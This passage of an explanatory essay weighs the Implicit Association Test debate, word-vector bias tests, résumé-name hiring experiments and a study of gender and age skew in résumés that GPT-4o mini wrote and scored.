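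Replication Index's *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026) presents the critics' case against such individual feedback. It argues that IAT scores mix a person's attitude with cultural associations and effects of the task itself, though it does not dispute that discrimination exists. One of these task effects is a "color-valence confound" in the race test, the same ambiguity of "black" and "white" that makes the word association test for chat assistants harder to interpret.

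In 2025, Axt and colleagues published an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by scientists who disagree, but it did not settle the debate over the Implicit Association Test. Its statistical model treats hidden and openly stated attitudes as separate, with a correlation of 0.41. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that this result depends on strong assumptions in the model, and that the team included no critic trained in psychological measurement.

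Many defenders now base their argument on averages over places and periods. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge the debate about individual scores but say that population averages are moderately to strongly related to meaningful outcomes. Lewis and Lupyan make the same argument. The statistics support part of it, because averaging many people's scores removes almost all the noise. In the race data, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the average of 10,000 people has a standard error of 0.44 ÷ √10,000, or 0.0044.

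Averaging removes only errors that differ at random from person to person. If everyone responds a little slower because "black" is a gloomy colour, the average of ten million people still includes that delay. Places with different averages also differ in other ways, so a link between those averages and inequality could have many causes. In Lewis and Lupyan's data, for example, countries with a weaker career-family association on the IAT had more women among their science and engineering graduates (a correlation of −0.54).

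### What "human-like bias" can mean

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe their test on word vectors as loosely analogous to an IAT given to a whole population, because the vectors blend the writing of a great many people. Population-level results are the best-supported kind of IAT result, so the dispute over the IAT matters less for models.

The critics' view may explain the match. If IAT scores partly reflect associations common in a culture, whether or not the person taking the test agrees with them, then a program that learns from the culture's text should reproduce those associations. Consistent with this, Lewis and Lupyan found that the associations in a language were related to its speakers' IAT scores, but were not reliably related to what the speakers said when asked directly.

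Calling a model's bias "human-like" is therefore reasonable if it means that the model's associations run in the same direction as the average IAT result. But the phrase often also suggests that the model has a hidden attitude that will affect its decisions, as a person's would. Psychologists haven't established that this happens in people, so a resemblance to IAT results can't establish that it happens in models. The evidence has to come from what the models do. If a model convicts defendants more often when they write in African American English, that result doesn't depend on whether the IAT is valid.

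### The names on the résumés

Field experiments directly measure how people are treated. In the best known, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés and varied the names on them. Applicants with typically white names were 50% more likely to get an interview than applicants with typically Black names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use this study as their benchmark.

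Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a larger experiment that sent more than 83,000 made-up applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often, a relative difference of roughly 9%. This gap is smaller than the one reported in 2004, but the employers and jobs were different, so the comparison doesn't show that discrimination has fallen. The gap varied widely between companies, and about a fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

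The résumé names that scored 1.50 on WEAT come from the 2004 experiment. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues present that score as a replication of the hiring result, on the assumption that closeness to pleasant words can stand in for an invitation to an interview. (The likeness between 1.50 and 50% is a coincidence.)

The comparison depends almost entirely on that assumption, because the vectors contain no information about employers. The result shows that two groups of names that employers treated differently also differ in vectors trained on a web crawl. Recruiters may have learned to dislike some names from the same sort of text. They may also have read the names as a sign of social class, or the difference in the vectors may come from how rare the Black names are. With the original word list, the same names gave −0.37 in Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which reverses the association but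 is not evidence that employers favour Black applicants.

WEAT compares only groups of names, and a finer test would compare individual names. If recruiters hold the same association that appears in text, then within each racial group the names closest to unpleasant words should get the fewest interviews.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue from their results that anyone who attributes an unjust decision to institutions or deliberate prejudice must first show that the decision-maker wasn't just unthinkingly repeating patterns absorbed with language. But some of the 108 companies turned away far more Black applicants than others, even though their recruiters all grew up with much the same English. Language alone can't explain that difference, so how a company hires must matter too.

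### Whether models pass stereotypes on to people

If people absorb associations from what they read and see, a model that repeats a stereotype could strengthen it. Guilbeault and colleagues come closest to testing this, but the part of their study that involved people used Google Images rather than a conversational model.

Researchers randomly assigned 459 Americans to two groups. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. The other searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving the same estimates. Compared with the second group, people who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 1.75 years lower, and people who uploaded a picture of a man estimated one 0.64 years higher.

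Those figures don't isolate the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who already imagines flight attendants as young women may pick a picture of a young woman. The group that saw no pictures of occupations also guessed younger, by 2.15 years, for occupations they believed to be mostly female. Searching for images widened that gap by 0.84 years, a statistically significant effect, but most of the gap existed without the search.

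For ChatGPT, the researchers tested only the model's output. In June 2024, they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. This resembles the career half of the career-family association, since ChatGPT gave women shorter careers based only on their names.

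It then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Ana Macanovic commented that AI models actively reproduce distorted ideas about age and sex rather than merely inheriting them (Nature Asia, 2025). The résumés support her comment, but the effect on the scores was slight. Each extra year of age added 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, so twenty years would add less than one point more. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

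A fraction of a point could still decide who makes a shortlist when most scores are near the top of the scale. That would depend on how recruiters use the scores, and Guilbeault and colleagues did not show the scores to any recruiters. They could test this by giving the same applications to four groups of recruiters, with men's names on the applications for two groups and women's names for the other two. One group in each pair would also see the scores that ChatGPT assigns to the applications.
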